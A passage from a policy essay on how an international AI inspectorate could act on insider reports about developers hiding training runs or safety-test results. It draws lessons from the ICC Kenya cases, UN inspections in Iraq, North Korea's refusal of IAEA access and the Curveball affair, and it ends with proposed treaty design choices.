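Outsiders may still have more evidence available than ICC prosecutors did. Large training runs need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and usually a building visible in satellite images. Chip makers, shippers and cloud providers in other countries may have their own records. But none of this evidence shows what the chips were computing, and it does little to expose a small group of researchers hiding the results of a test.

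Punishing retaliation would also depend on the state. In a cooperative country, courts could fine a company or order it to reinstate someone, but the main difficulty would be proving the company's motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Even if retaliation can't be proved in such a case, other employees may conclude that objecting would put their jobs at risk.

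If the state were hostile, the people responsible would probably be as safe from arrest as Barasa and Bett have been. An inspectorate could publish their names, but it would need that state to arrest them.

### Why a recantation would do less damage

A court and an inspectorate differ most in what they need from an insider. The ICC had to prove guilt with witnesses whom the defence could identify and question, often years later. An inspectorate can use a tip to decide where to look and then rely on what its own inspectors find.

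An inspectorate can act on much weaker information than a court can. Suppose one site in 50 is breaking the rules and three tips in ten are correct. No court could convict somebody on a 30 per cent chance of guilt, but inspectors who followed such tips would find violations 15 times as often as inspectors who chose sites at random. They would also keep any training logs they had copied before the insider withdrew.

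Something like this happened in Iraq. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, led UN inspectors to a large store of documents at his farm and claimed that he had hidden them there. Gunmen killed Kamel, the inspectors' most important source, within days of his return to Iraq the following February, but the inspectors still had the documents.

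Kamel's death also shows the limits of the comparison, since inspectors can succeed even if their source dies. If inspectors no longer need someone's testimony, governments may lose interest in paying for that person's protection.

The advantage also depends on what the insider is reporting. A training run leaves logs, electricity bills and worn-out hardware, but an executive who tells two colleagues in a corridor to hide a worrying test result may leave no record. An inspectorate would need witnesses to describe that conversation, just as the ICC did for the alleged meetings at Ruto's house. It would also need witnesses if its findings led to a criminal trial or to sanctions that a company could challenge in court.

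### When the state refuses access

Inspectors can't gather their own evidence if a government keeps them out. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the beginning of April, the agency's board had found the country in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, far more quickly than the ICC ruled against Kenya. The quick response didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

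Other governments learned from the refusal, within weeks and without a witness, that North Korea was unwilling to open the sites. But a state may refuse to protect military secrets unrelated to the accusation, so a refusal is weaker evidence than a set of training logs. After a refusal, the insider is again in the position of a Kenyan witness, as the only person who can say what is inside.

### When the inspection reveals the source

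Sometimes the visit itself exposes the insider. If inspectors go straight to the records of one training run at the invented laboratory, the company can guess that somebody told them about the run, and it has a list of six people to investigate first.

Routine visits give informants some cover. If the inspectorate makes 20 random visits a year and five that follow a tip, the chance that any given visit followed a tip is only one in five, though a company with something to hide will put it higher. The cover disappears if inspectors ask for something unusual, so they would have to request and review the same range of records everywhere, including many they don't need.

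Waiting helps too, because more people will have learned about the run by then. But it also gives the company more time to delete the logs. The inspectorate would have to decide case by case, and the insider should have a say because they will suffer if the inspectorate guesses wrong. Occasionally it will be right not to act on a true report until a second source turns up.

### When somebody plants a false tip

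A company could report a rival to tie up the rival's staff or to expose its secrets to inspectors, some of whom may leak them. A state could submit several convincing but false reports, let the inspectorate embarrass itself by acting on them, and then cite those failures to discredit a true report. AI has made it easy to forge the supporting emails and logs.

On-site checks are a good defence against false reports in principle. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. In February 2003, UN inspectors visited one of the places he had described and found a wall where he had said lorries drove through. He later admitted that he had lied. The check worked, but the United States had already used his story in its case for war and still invaded Iraq that March.

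Checks also cost money and reduce goodwill. If nine reports in ten are false, inspectors who visit every site will waste nine trips in ten. They could first compare each report with satellite images, chip sales or electricity use, and visit only the sites where some of this evidence fits the report. But inspectors may start demanding so much detail that only identifiable sources can provide it.

### Design choices

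What follows is inference from the Kenya cases and the comparisons above. No AI inspectorate has tried any of it.

A treaty should name the inspectorate as a lawful recipient of reports, and each member should have to write that into its employment and secrecy laws before the treaty takes effect there. Otherwise insiders would have to find out in court whether an inspectorate counts as a "public body". Protection for those who report should cover contractors, former staff and outside evaluators, and no contract should be able to remove it.

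Companies should have to preserve records before anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. Kenya's excuses were harder to test because years had passed. Developers should be required to keep training logs, safety tests and related messages for a fixed period, and to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each file with the inspectorate. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a file's contents, but inspectors can use it later to check whether the file has been changed, though not whether it was accurate when the company created it.

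Inspectors should look for several independent sources. The six people in the example might all have heard the same mistaken remark at the same meeting, and one of them might tell the company about the others. An engineer, an electricity supplier and a chip distributor would be a stronger combination. The sources should not know of one another, because prosecutors say the Kenyan bribery spread from witness to witness.

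Before the inspectorate accepts its first report, states should agree to take in insiders. The agreements should cover spouses, children and permission to work. Some should be with countries that don't have a large AI industry, so that relocation looks less like poaching. Skilled researchers will probably be easier to place than most ICC witnesses were. Someone other than the investigators should decide who is relocated, for the same reason that the ICC's prosecutors can't relocate their own witnesses.

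Refusing access should bring a penalty that does not depend on a new political decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. When one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member is publicly known to have demanded one, perhaps because each fears being inspected next. An AI treaty could add an automatic penalty for refusal, such as a halt to exports of advanced chips to the country. This would do less harm to a country that makes its own chips, and powerful states may not sign a treaty that contains it.

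Finally, the inspectorate should be honest with people who work under a hostile state. It could tell them which details would identify them, whether a host country has agreed to take them, and that the inspectorate may be unable to help their parents. Some would then decide not to report, and the inspectorate would have to accept that.
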